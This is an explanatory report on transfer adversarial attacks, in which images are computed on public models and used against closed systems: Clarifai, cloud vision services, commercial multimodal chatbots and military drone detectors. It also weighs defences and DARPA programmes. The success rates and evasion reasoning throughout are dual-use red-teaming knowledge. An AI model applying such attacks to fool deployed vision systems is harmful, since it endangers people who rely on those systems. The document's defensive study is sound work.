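*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of transfer to a closed commercial model, the online image-labelling service of the US company Clarifai. The researchers knew nothing about the company's network or training data. They took 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly, used public ImageNet networks to compute 400 altered versions, and sent those to the service.

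Half of the altered pictures were meant to cause any error, and most of them did. The other half were meant to produce a particular wrong label. In this second group, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the real subject for 57% of the pictures computed on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those computed on four networks together. It gave labels close to the intended one for only 2% of the VGG-16 pictures and 18% of the four-network pictures. For example, it labelled a picture of rose hips, altered to be classified as a Buddhist shrine, "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged the matches by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

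The typical size of the changes (the root mean square over all pixels) was about 24 on the 0-to-255 scale for the VGG-16 pictures and 31 for the ensemble's, while the usual limit in the tests described earlier was 8. The ensemble therefore had the advantage of larger changes as well as more surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that random noise transferred much less well than computed changes on their own networks, but they did not test random noise on Clarifai.

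Large changes to the images may also explain why the attacks transferred at all. The gradients of the five public networks in the study were almost at right angles to one another, so a small change along one network's gradient would hardly have affected another network. But the boundaries around the correct answer lay in similar places in all five networks, so a large enough change could cross several of them.

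### Clarifai and Project Maven

Clarifai later worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Its chief executive confirmed this in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) and wrote that the company was using the "same widely-available version" of its technology as other developers. An employee put the contract at $7 million for six months, according to BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*.

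The altered pictures of 2016 might not have fooled Maven. The researchers tested the service before Maven existed and used ordinary photographs, while Maven had to find people and vehicles in aerial footage. The chief executive's phrase could also describe a software platform on which customers train their own models, rather than one set of weights.

The Maven contract offers a possible example of how a supplier can lose its secrets. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) relays a Wired report that someone in Russia had hacked Clarifai, a Maven contractor, and that the company did not immediately tell the Defense Department. According to SC Magazine's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project*, a former employee made similar claims in a lawsuit, and an internal incident report said that malware might have exposed code and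 customer data in November 2017. Clarifai disputed some of the allegations. An intruder who copied a supplier's weights would know the model better than the army, which might not be allowed to inspect it.

### Four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on the services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to make 180 settings, and used each setting to alter 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They also tested gender recognition from faces on every service except Google's.

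Such services return several labels for each picture, each with a confidence score. The labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers listed by hand which ones counted as correct for each class. They counted an error if no correct label scored above a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. The table gives the resulting error rates for object recognition.

| Service | Average of all attacks from ResNet surrogates | Random noise | One-step attack from VGG-16 (estimate) |
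|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 39% | 45% |
| Baidu | 19% | 37% | 42% |
| Amazon | 7% | 17% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 6% | 25% | 30% |

The first column describes an attacker who picks a method at random. Its figures are low partly because three of the nine attacks use the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such changes seldom transfer. For the second column, the researchers raised or lowered every pixel value by about 25 at random, without using a gradient. They repeated this for each picture until the result fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times.

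The last column is approximate because it comes from adding up the relevant coefficients in the paper's statistical model. A well-chosen attack appears to have beaten noise by only about 5 to 13 percentage points. Much of what looks like transfer in this test may be ordinary damage to the picture. Mao and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between error rates and the total size of the change.

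They also checked rules of thumb from laboratory studies, and several failed:

- Demontis and colleagues had found that simple surrogates transfer better. Here VGG-16 caused errors about 8 points more often than either the shallower or the deeper versions of VGG, and the depth of a ResNet made no difference to object recognition.
- An earlier study had found that attacks made on VGG networks transfer best. Against the commercial services, no family of networks was consistently the best surrogate.
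- One-step attacks did beat their multi-step versions, as in earlier work. But none of the nine attacks used momentum, which reversed that order in the tests by Wang and colleagues.
- Earlier work, including that of Liu's group, suggested that attacks computed on a single network almost never produce the intended wrong label on another. On average, the label that the surrogate gave the altered picture also appeared among the service's answers for 3% to 10% of pictures.

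In object recognition, attacks built with surrogates that had a public ImageNet backbone caused an error rate about 2 points lower than attacks built with surrogates trained from scratch. If the four services had used the same public weights without changing them much, the public backbone should have made the attacks clearly more effective. The test therefore gives no sign that the services inherited weaknesses from those weights, though they may have started from others.

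### Closed chatbots and CLIP

Companies now sell closed multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Many open multimodal models process images with CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on captioned images, or a similar image-text encoder. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish what theirs use to process images.

Researchers usually attack a closed model by taking two unrelated photographs, a source and a target. They change the source slightly until its CLIP features resemble the target's, then ask the closed model to describe the altered photograph. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) proposes using a single public CLIP model to attack classifiers, image search, image generators and chatbots without knowing how they are built.

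A single encoder seems to be a poor surrogate for the closed models of 2026. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack that matches fine details of the two pictures and filters out the part of the gradient most likely to be specific to the surrogate. The attack succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 when it used one CLIP encoder, and 44.5% and 76.8% when it used three.

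*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the DINOv2 backbone and a small open multimodal model. The attack matches the overall features of the two pictures and groups of features from different parts of them, and it varies brightness and colour balance while computing the change. The team tested it in August 2026 on five of the newest commercial models.

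Both studies used 1,000 pairs of everyday photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 16. The closed model captioned the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating reached about 0.5.

| Closed model | Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Three CLIP encoders | 44.5% |
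| Claude Opus 4.6 | Three CLIP encoders | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Three CLIP encoders | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Five, including CLIP | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Five, including CLIP | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five, including CLIP | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Five, including CLIP | 81.2% |

These rates are unlikely to come from a lenient judge, because four older attacks in the first study scored 0% or 1% on the same closed models. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help much. The rate was still 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can't easily use reasoning to identify a truck if the features it works from describe something else.

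Attacks made on CLIP also transfer to open models with other encoders, so their success against closed models does not show that those models contain CLIP. The attacks do seem to succeed less often on other encoders. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which concerns shopping agents, reports a success rate of 82% on a CLIP encoder, compared with 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, two encoders from outside the CLIP family. The paper presents these rounded figures as preliminary. They suggest that a closed product derived from a public model would be easier to attack than one that was not, though the latter would still be far from safe.

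### From a wrong caption to a missed truck

An attack that spoils a chatbot's caption is weak evidence that a similar attack would work on a drone's detector. The caption is one short summary of the whole picture, limited to 25 words in Jia's test, so a change that shifts the overall impression can spoil it. To hide a truck from a detector, the attacker has to suppress every box around it. A chatbot must also be able to describe almost anything, so the attacker can push the image's features towards those of a cat or a kitchen. An army's detector may recognise only six kinds of vehicle, which would leave the attacker fewer wrong answers to aim for.

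The success criterion also doesn't measure whether an attack hides an object. GPT-4o compared the caption with the target picture, not the original, so a caption that mentioned both the attacker's false subject and the real truck could pass. An attack that failed to produce the false subject may still have made the model overlook the truck. The rates could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a detector, though making a model report a chosen object is usually harder than making it miss one.

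Some evidence suggests that CLIP can help in attacks on detectors. In the supplementary material for *GAMA*, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) trained a network to generate perturbations, using an ordinary public classifier as the surrogate and CLIP as an additional guide. On everyday photographs, the perturbations cut the average score of four COCO detectors from 0.594 to between 0.056 and 0.187, depending on the classifier. But with one of the three classifiers, an older method without CLIP lowered the score further, to 0.113 rather than 0.187. The targets were also public detectors, and the generator had learned from COCO pictures like theirs.

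None of these studies tested an attack on a closed detector made for military images. Such a detector would probably share less with CLIP than a general chatbot does, and a printed pattern would again have to work when seen through a camera. But the chatbot results show that keeping weights, data and design secret doesn't by itself stop attacks computed on public models, even when the company has very large private datasets.

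### When many systems have one supplier

A closed model can also create a weakness that doesn't depend on its similarity to public models. If an army buys the same detector for its scout drones, attack drones and ground cameras, they will all tend to miss the same things.

Suppose two drones pass over each truck, and each drone's detector misses 10% of trucks. If the misses are independent, both drones miss 10% of 10%, which is 1%. If the detectors always fail on the same trucks, both miss 10%, and the second drone adds nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere between. For two detectors with the same miss rate p and a correlation r between their misses:

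**share of trucks that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the share is 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent detectors. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, because the result would be 10% in both cases.

Buying models from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently, because transfer attacks work when separately built models fail on the same picture. Jia and colleagues report separate success rates for attacks on five commercial models from three companies. About 13% of the altered pictures would fool all five if success on each model were independent, and 56% would if every picture that fooled the most resistant model also fooled the rest. The reported rates are consistent with either case.

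There is a good argument for concentration, though. A large supplier can afford more test pictures and more specialists than ten small teams, and when one customer reports a fault, the supplier can repair it for all of them. Independence is also worth little if the detectors are bad. Two unrelated detectors that each miss 30% of trucks will both miss 9%, while two copies of a well-tested detector that misses 4% will both miss only that 4%.

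An effective attack can reverse that comparison. Suppose a pattern makes the shared detector miss 60% of the trucks that carry it. The same pattern works less well on the two unrelated detectors, which each miss 50% of these trucks, so 25% get past both. In this example, the two worse detectors together find more trucks than the shared one only if more than one truck in eight carries the pattern. An opponent also has more reason to work on a pattern, or to break into a supplier, when success would affect a whole army's drones.

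Central repair helps only if the supplier can repair this kind of fault. A programmer can often correct a software bug in one place, but an adversarial weakness may be spread through the whole network. The newest chatbots roughly indicate how quickly such weaknesses fade without a specific remedy. The success rate of the attack by Jia and colleagues fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are different models, and the changes may have nothing to do with security work.

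Fixing a weakness in the model also takes longer on drones than in an online service. An online provider can replace its model for every customer overnight, but an army has to test the new version, retrieve the drones already at the front and load the new version onto each aircraft. Until the update is finished, a pattern that works on one of the old copies will probably work on the others.

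## What can be done about inherited weaknesses?

An attack prepared on a public model works only if the opponent has correctly guessed the parent of the drone's detector (the public model the army started from), the detector has kept that model's weaknesses, and no other check on the drone finds the truck. The army can try to prevent any of these conditions, but most of the remedies reduce accuracy or require more computing power or photographs.

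### Starting from a different model

The army could start from a public model whose developer had already trained it to resist attacks. The usual method is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the worst version of each image:

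**find the θ that minimises the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), taking the maximum over every δ with |δ| ≤ ε.**

Developers usually approximate the worst δ with projected gradient descent. If they take ten steps for each image, they calculate eleven gradients instead of one, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. For YOLO26, which was trained with 150 passes over 1.74 million images, this would raise the number of gradient calculations from 261 million to nearly 2.9 billion.

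If the army freezes a robust backbone, its detector inherits some protection. In the earlier example, an attack moved a truck's features a distance of 3, which lowered its score from 2.5 to −0.5. If adversarial training had limited the movement to a distance of 1, the score could have fallen by at most about 1.1, the length of the head's weight vector (1, 0.5), and the drone would still have found the truck. The drone could still miss a half-hidden truck with an initial score of 0.8.

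If the army trains every layer, the protection may fade. Ordinary fine-tuning reinforces any pattern that helps the network recognise trucks, including the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, so the network can relearn them from the army's photographs. How much robustness survives has to be measured. The main fine-tuning experiments by Arakelyan's and Zheng's groups don't show this because they used ordinary backbones.

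The limit ε is a more serious problem when the opponent is trying to hide trucks. A network that resists changes of up to 8 brightness levels may still fail against a patch, which can turn a black pixel white. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduces a defence against patches but doesn't compare its robustness with that of defences against faint perturbations, because they address different attacks. The opponent can also download the robust model and use it as a surrogate.

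A private starting model would avoid that last problem. In the 2020 experiment with handwritten digits, networks that started from random weights resisted a transferred attack far better than networks that started from the surrogate's weights.

The main obstacle is the number of pictures. If labelling one image takes a minute, labelling 5,000 would take 83 hours, but matching the 1.74 million in Objects365 would take 29,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. An army with a large archive of drone video could avoid most of the labelling, because a backbone can learn from unlabelled pictures, as all 21 backbones in the study by Arakelyan and colleagues did. The army would still have to pay for the computing.

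Keeping a model's weights private helps much less if the model was trained on public images. In tests by Ding and colleagues, detectors trained separately on COCO lost most of their mAP to attacks developed against one another. A private backbone also becomes a valuable secret. If the army uses it unchanged in all its detectors, an opponent who can read the weights from one captured drone has the backbone of every other drone.

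### Changing the fine-tuned model

Adversarial training requires much less computing during fine-tuning, when the army has only a few thousand images, but it can make the detector worse at its ordinary work. *DetectorGuard* reports a loss of about 26% of a detector's average precision on unaltered PASCAL VOC photographs. The loss would affect every flight, whether or not any truck carried a pattern.

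Suppose an ordinary detector misses 10% of plain trucks and 60% of trucks with an adversarial pattern, while an adversarially trained one misses 25% and 35%. The second detector finds more trucks overall only if more than 37.5% of them carry the pattern.

Retraining a detector against one known trick can restore nearly all the accuracy lost to it. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained a detector on radar images of military vehicles, and added the simulated echo of a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that shows up as a bright spot. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 57 to 32. After retraining on such images, it scored 56 with the reflectors in place.

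However, an opponent can compute a new pattern whenever the old one stops working, whereas a corner reflector always produces much the same bright spot. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, finds that defences built against known attacks are not effective against new ones.

An army that mainly fears attacks made on the parent model could train its detector on those attacks. Because the parent doesn't change during fine-tuning, the army could compute the altered images once and reuse them, instead of computing new ones against the changing detector at every training step. But the opponent may choose a different attack on the same parent.

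The army could also run two detectors with different backbones and report a truck if either finds one. Zhang and colleagues call such ensembles a powerful countermeasure, citing a 2019 study by Pang and colleagues, but they did not test one on camera images. An opponent can respond by computing its attack on several surrogates.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack against four surrogate classifiers, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and it fooled both on nearly every image. This suggests that an opponent who has copies of both models in an ensemble could defeat them together.

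An attacker may be able to fool an ensemble without access to its member models. The best attack computed on ResNet-50 alone fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%, so at least 89.4% of the images must have fooled both, despite their different designs. An ensemble of the two would have failed against this attack. It would have stopped a plain ten-step attack, which fooled ViT on only 7.5% of images and so can't have fooled both models on more than that.

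These were classifiers under digital attack. Two networks that are both wrong may give different wrong labels, which the drone could use as a sign that something is wrong. An ensemble of detectors might also do better if the army fine-tuned each from a different parent model on private photographs. In the aerial tests by Dai and colleagues, an attack computed on three YOLO models considerably reduced the performance of other YOLO models, but the published averages don't show how often it hid the same object from several detectors at once.

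Running two similar detectors takes about twice the computing, which matters on a battery-powered drone, and both will produce false alarms. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for self-driving cars that also uses an ensemble, includes a version that starts only after an object has disappeared from the detector's output. This version let slightly more attacks succeed. It makes sense for a car that has already detected a stop sign, but a truck that carries a working pattern when it enters the drone's view may never be detected, in which case nothing disappears and the defence doesn't start.

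### Hiding the parent

Two steps that take little effort can make it harder for an opponent to guess the parent model. An army can leave the parent's name out of papers, tenders and public licence notices where the licence allows it, and it can choose a less popular parent.

RAND's experiment suggests that keeping the design and training data secret gives little protection, since an attacker who knew neither did almost as much damage as one who knew both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that revealing such details gave only minor advantages, and that an army should weigh the cost of protecting them. They still recommend making the weights and training data the priority for protection.

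Knowing the parent model probably helps an attacker more than that experiment suggests, because no attacker in it had the weights from which the defender started. But only a few open detectors are popular, so an opponent who doesn't know the parent can attack several of them at once. The tests on closed chatbots also show that attacks can succeed when the parent is unknown. Keeping the parent secret is therefore an easy way to supplement other defences, but a poor substitute for them.

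If the opponent steals a model, the army can replace it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the defender splits its training data into equal parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. After the switch, the attacker has only the old model's weights and has to rely on attacks built on that model also working against the new one.

Reserve models each trained on a third of CIFAR-10 had 10% to 12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The single model was 8% accurate when the attacker had its exact weights, so switching to a reserve model would have raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. The report doesn't give the reserve models' accuracy on unaltered images. Some of their extra errors may come from having less training data.

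RAND's other results suggest that a reserve model with a different design, trained on all the data, might do better than one trained on a third of it. When the attacker had the defender's training data but the wrong design, the defender's model was 16% accurate under attack. The differences are small and the networks were tiny, but the idea would suit the truck-spotting drone. The army could fine-tune a second detector from a different public parent on the same photographs, and keep it off every drone until it was needed. If both detectors came from the same parent, an attack on that parent might work on either. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, but don't say how to train them.

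Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the image before it reaches the network, for example by shuffling its pixels in a secret order. They report that this made attacks much less effective, though they give no figure, and that the model lost 20% of its accuracy. Networks rely on local patterns such as edges, which shuffling breaks up.

Shuffling pixels in a secret order could have greater drawbacks for an army that builds on public models. Public weights respond to edges and textures that a shuffled image no longer contains, so the army would lose much of the benefit of downloading them. A detector also has to place a box around the truck, which is harder when neighbouring pixels have been scattered. An opponent who recovered the secret order from a captured drone could use it to design the attack.

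### Checking the image by other means

A second check can find a vehicle even if the detector keeps every weakness it inherited. One possible check is based on RAND's field test, in which printed patches on a Jeep stopped working when the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. If a drone at 100 ft shrinks its image to a quarter of the width, the Jeep appears about as large as it would from 400 ft, and the fine pattern blurs away. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking each image at several sizes, ideally with a separate model for each, and combining the results.

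Running the same network on copies of the image at half and a quarter of the original width adds only about 31% to the computation, because the copies have a quarter and a sixteenth as many pixels. The method fails if the truck is already so small that shrinking it hides it from the detector. An opponent can also compute a coarser pattern that survives shrinking, but that pattern needs a larger patch. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing the method on their own footage.

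Using different types of sensor offers a stronger check, because a printed pattern has little effect on radar. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attacks were limited to one type of sensor. CDUPatch, the 2025 attack that used sunlight to warm a coloured board, has since fooled both colour and infrared detectors with a single pattern. A second camera therefore helps less if one pattern can work against both. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would be harder to fool this way but would add weight, cost and power use.

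The army also has to decide what to do when sensors give conflicting results. If a pattern hides a truck from the colour camera and foliage hides it from the infrared camera, a majority vote misses the truck even if the radar detects it. Reporting every object that any sensor detects avoids this but adds false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an accident in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car with lidar, radar and a camera killed a pedestrian. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep this record, and US investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. RAND advises keeping a running record of every object and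 matching new detections to it, whatever class each sensor assigns.

Other defences look for the patch. *DetectorGuard* adds a robust component that estimates where objects are, and raises an alarm if the ordinary detector has not drawn a box around one of them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that this lowers performance on unaltered images by less than 1%. For some objects, the method can prove that no patch within its assumptions will hide them without triggering an alarm.

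That proof matters because attackers have broken many defences that had only passed tests. An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account and searches for a pattern that beats both the defence and the detector. A proof covers every such pattern, but only for objects the method can certify and the kinds of patch it assumes. *DetectorGuard* was evaluated on street scenes and everyday photographs. A truck seen from far above has few pixels outside its patch, which may be too few for the method to certify it.

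The National Academies say certified methods are generally restrictive, and often slow and harmful to accuracy. They also note progress with vision transformers, which perform well when much of an image is masked.

### What defence bodies are doing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several years on defences in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that covered broad categories of attack. The programme's public results include Armory, a platform for testing defences, and APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches on object detectors. Google researchers contributed deliberately simple defences for others to practise attacking.

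The programme was due to end in fiscal 2024, with a final budget request of $10 million. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. This transfer doesn't show whether any fielded detector uses them.

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attacks. It is building a "red team" to attack, as an enemy would, ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* page explains that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

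The planned exercises come close to the conditions of a real transfer attack. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), bidders should expect small recognition models and several kinds of sensor. The exercises will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The government may supply a surrogate system, but the attackers should be ready to use their own. If the organisers include the public model the target was built on among the surrogates, the exercises could measure how much that model helps an attacker.

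SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year schedule with four months of planning, nine months of exercises on ground vehicles and then a similar stage with drones. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop attack techniques for the programme. Outsiders may learn little from the exercises, because DARPA has to approve any publication. The programme also doesn't cover making the targets more robust, although the red team will share its findings with the defenders.

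The National Academies warn the Air Force that an attack developed on a more accessible model may transfer to a protected one, and they make this a research priority. Earlier in the same chapter, they find that published attacks require unimpeded access to the model and are therefore unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems. The warning is more relevant to a detector built on a public model, because the adversary already has unimpeded access to a closely related model. The Academies recommend that the Air Force fund research on how much performance it must give up for robustness, and test this under operational conditions.

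Some failures will still happen, so armies also need to recover quickly. Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to radar and jamming in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that was faster to notice its equipment had been defeated and replace it. They estimate that software updates take hours and training people takes weeks, but the time needed to notice an attack depends largely on luck and spot checks. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, recommends fallback options, recovery plans and reviews after serious incidents. It also warns that states may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction.

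### Recording the parent

An army can't test its detector for inherited weaknesses unless it knows what the detector was built from. A useful lineage record would list the exact public model file, the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the layers that the developer froze and any later compression. If researchers found a weakness in a public model, the army could look up which of its drones use detectors built from that model.

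In their advice on network security, the National Academies propose a full survey of AI components, the data behind them and the trained models in use. The survey is meant to control who can access them, but it could also record which model each trained model was built from.

For public pretrained models, Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures, audits, and testing on an isolated computer. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. It shows whether anyone has altered the file since its release, but it can't reveal a weakness that was already there.

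### Attacking the detector from its own parent

Before fielding a detector, the army should attack it with patterns computed on the public model it was built on. The army already has all it needs to do this, namely the downloaded model, its own photographs and the finished detector. Zhang and colleagues already recommend measuring attack rates on production models.

The test needs several comparisons, because a high miss rate alone doesn't show that the parent was responsible. An invented set of results for patches of equal size illustrates this:

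| Pattern on the trucks | Trucks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Random colours | 18% |
| Computed on an unrelated open detector | 30% |
| Computed on the parent | 55% |
| Computed on the finished detector | 80% |

In this test, covering part of the truck raises the share of trucks hidden by 8 percentage points, and patterns designed against the parent model hide 25 points more than patterns designed against an unrelated detector. The army could then retrain more layers or start from another parent, and run the test again. If the parent's patterns had hidden only 31% of the trucks, changing the parent would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on another sensor.

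The testers should count the trucks that the detector fails to box at the drone's confidence threshold, rather than rely on mean average precision (mAP). They also need enough independent passes to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 400 passes, a miss rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but 400 frames from one video give a much less precise estimate because they aren't independent. Digital tests can eliminate weak adversarial patterns with little effort. The testers should then print the strongest ones and film them from the drone's working heights.

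A supplier may refuse to name the parent of a closed model. The army could make disclosure a condition of the contract, or have an independent laboratory run the test and report only the results. Those results would need protection too, because a list of patterns that work would be useful to an opponent.

A good test result applies only to the attacks the testers tried. For example, a developer who had tested a DINO-based model only with PAP would have badly underestimated the danger. When better attacks appear, the army would therefore have to repeat the test, including on drones already in service.
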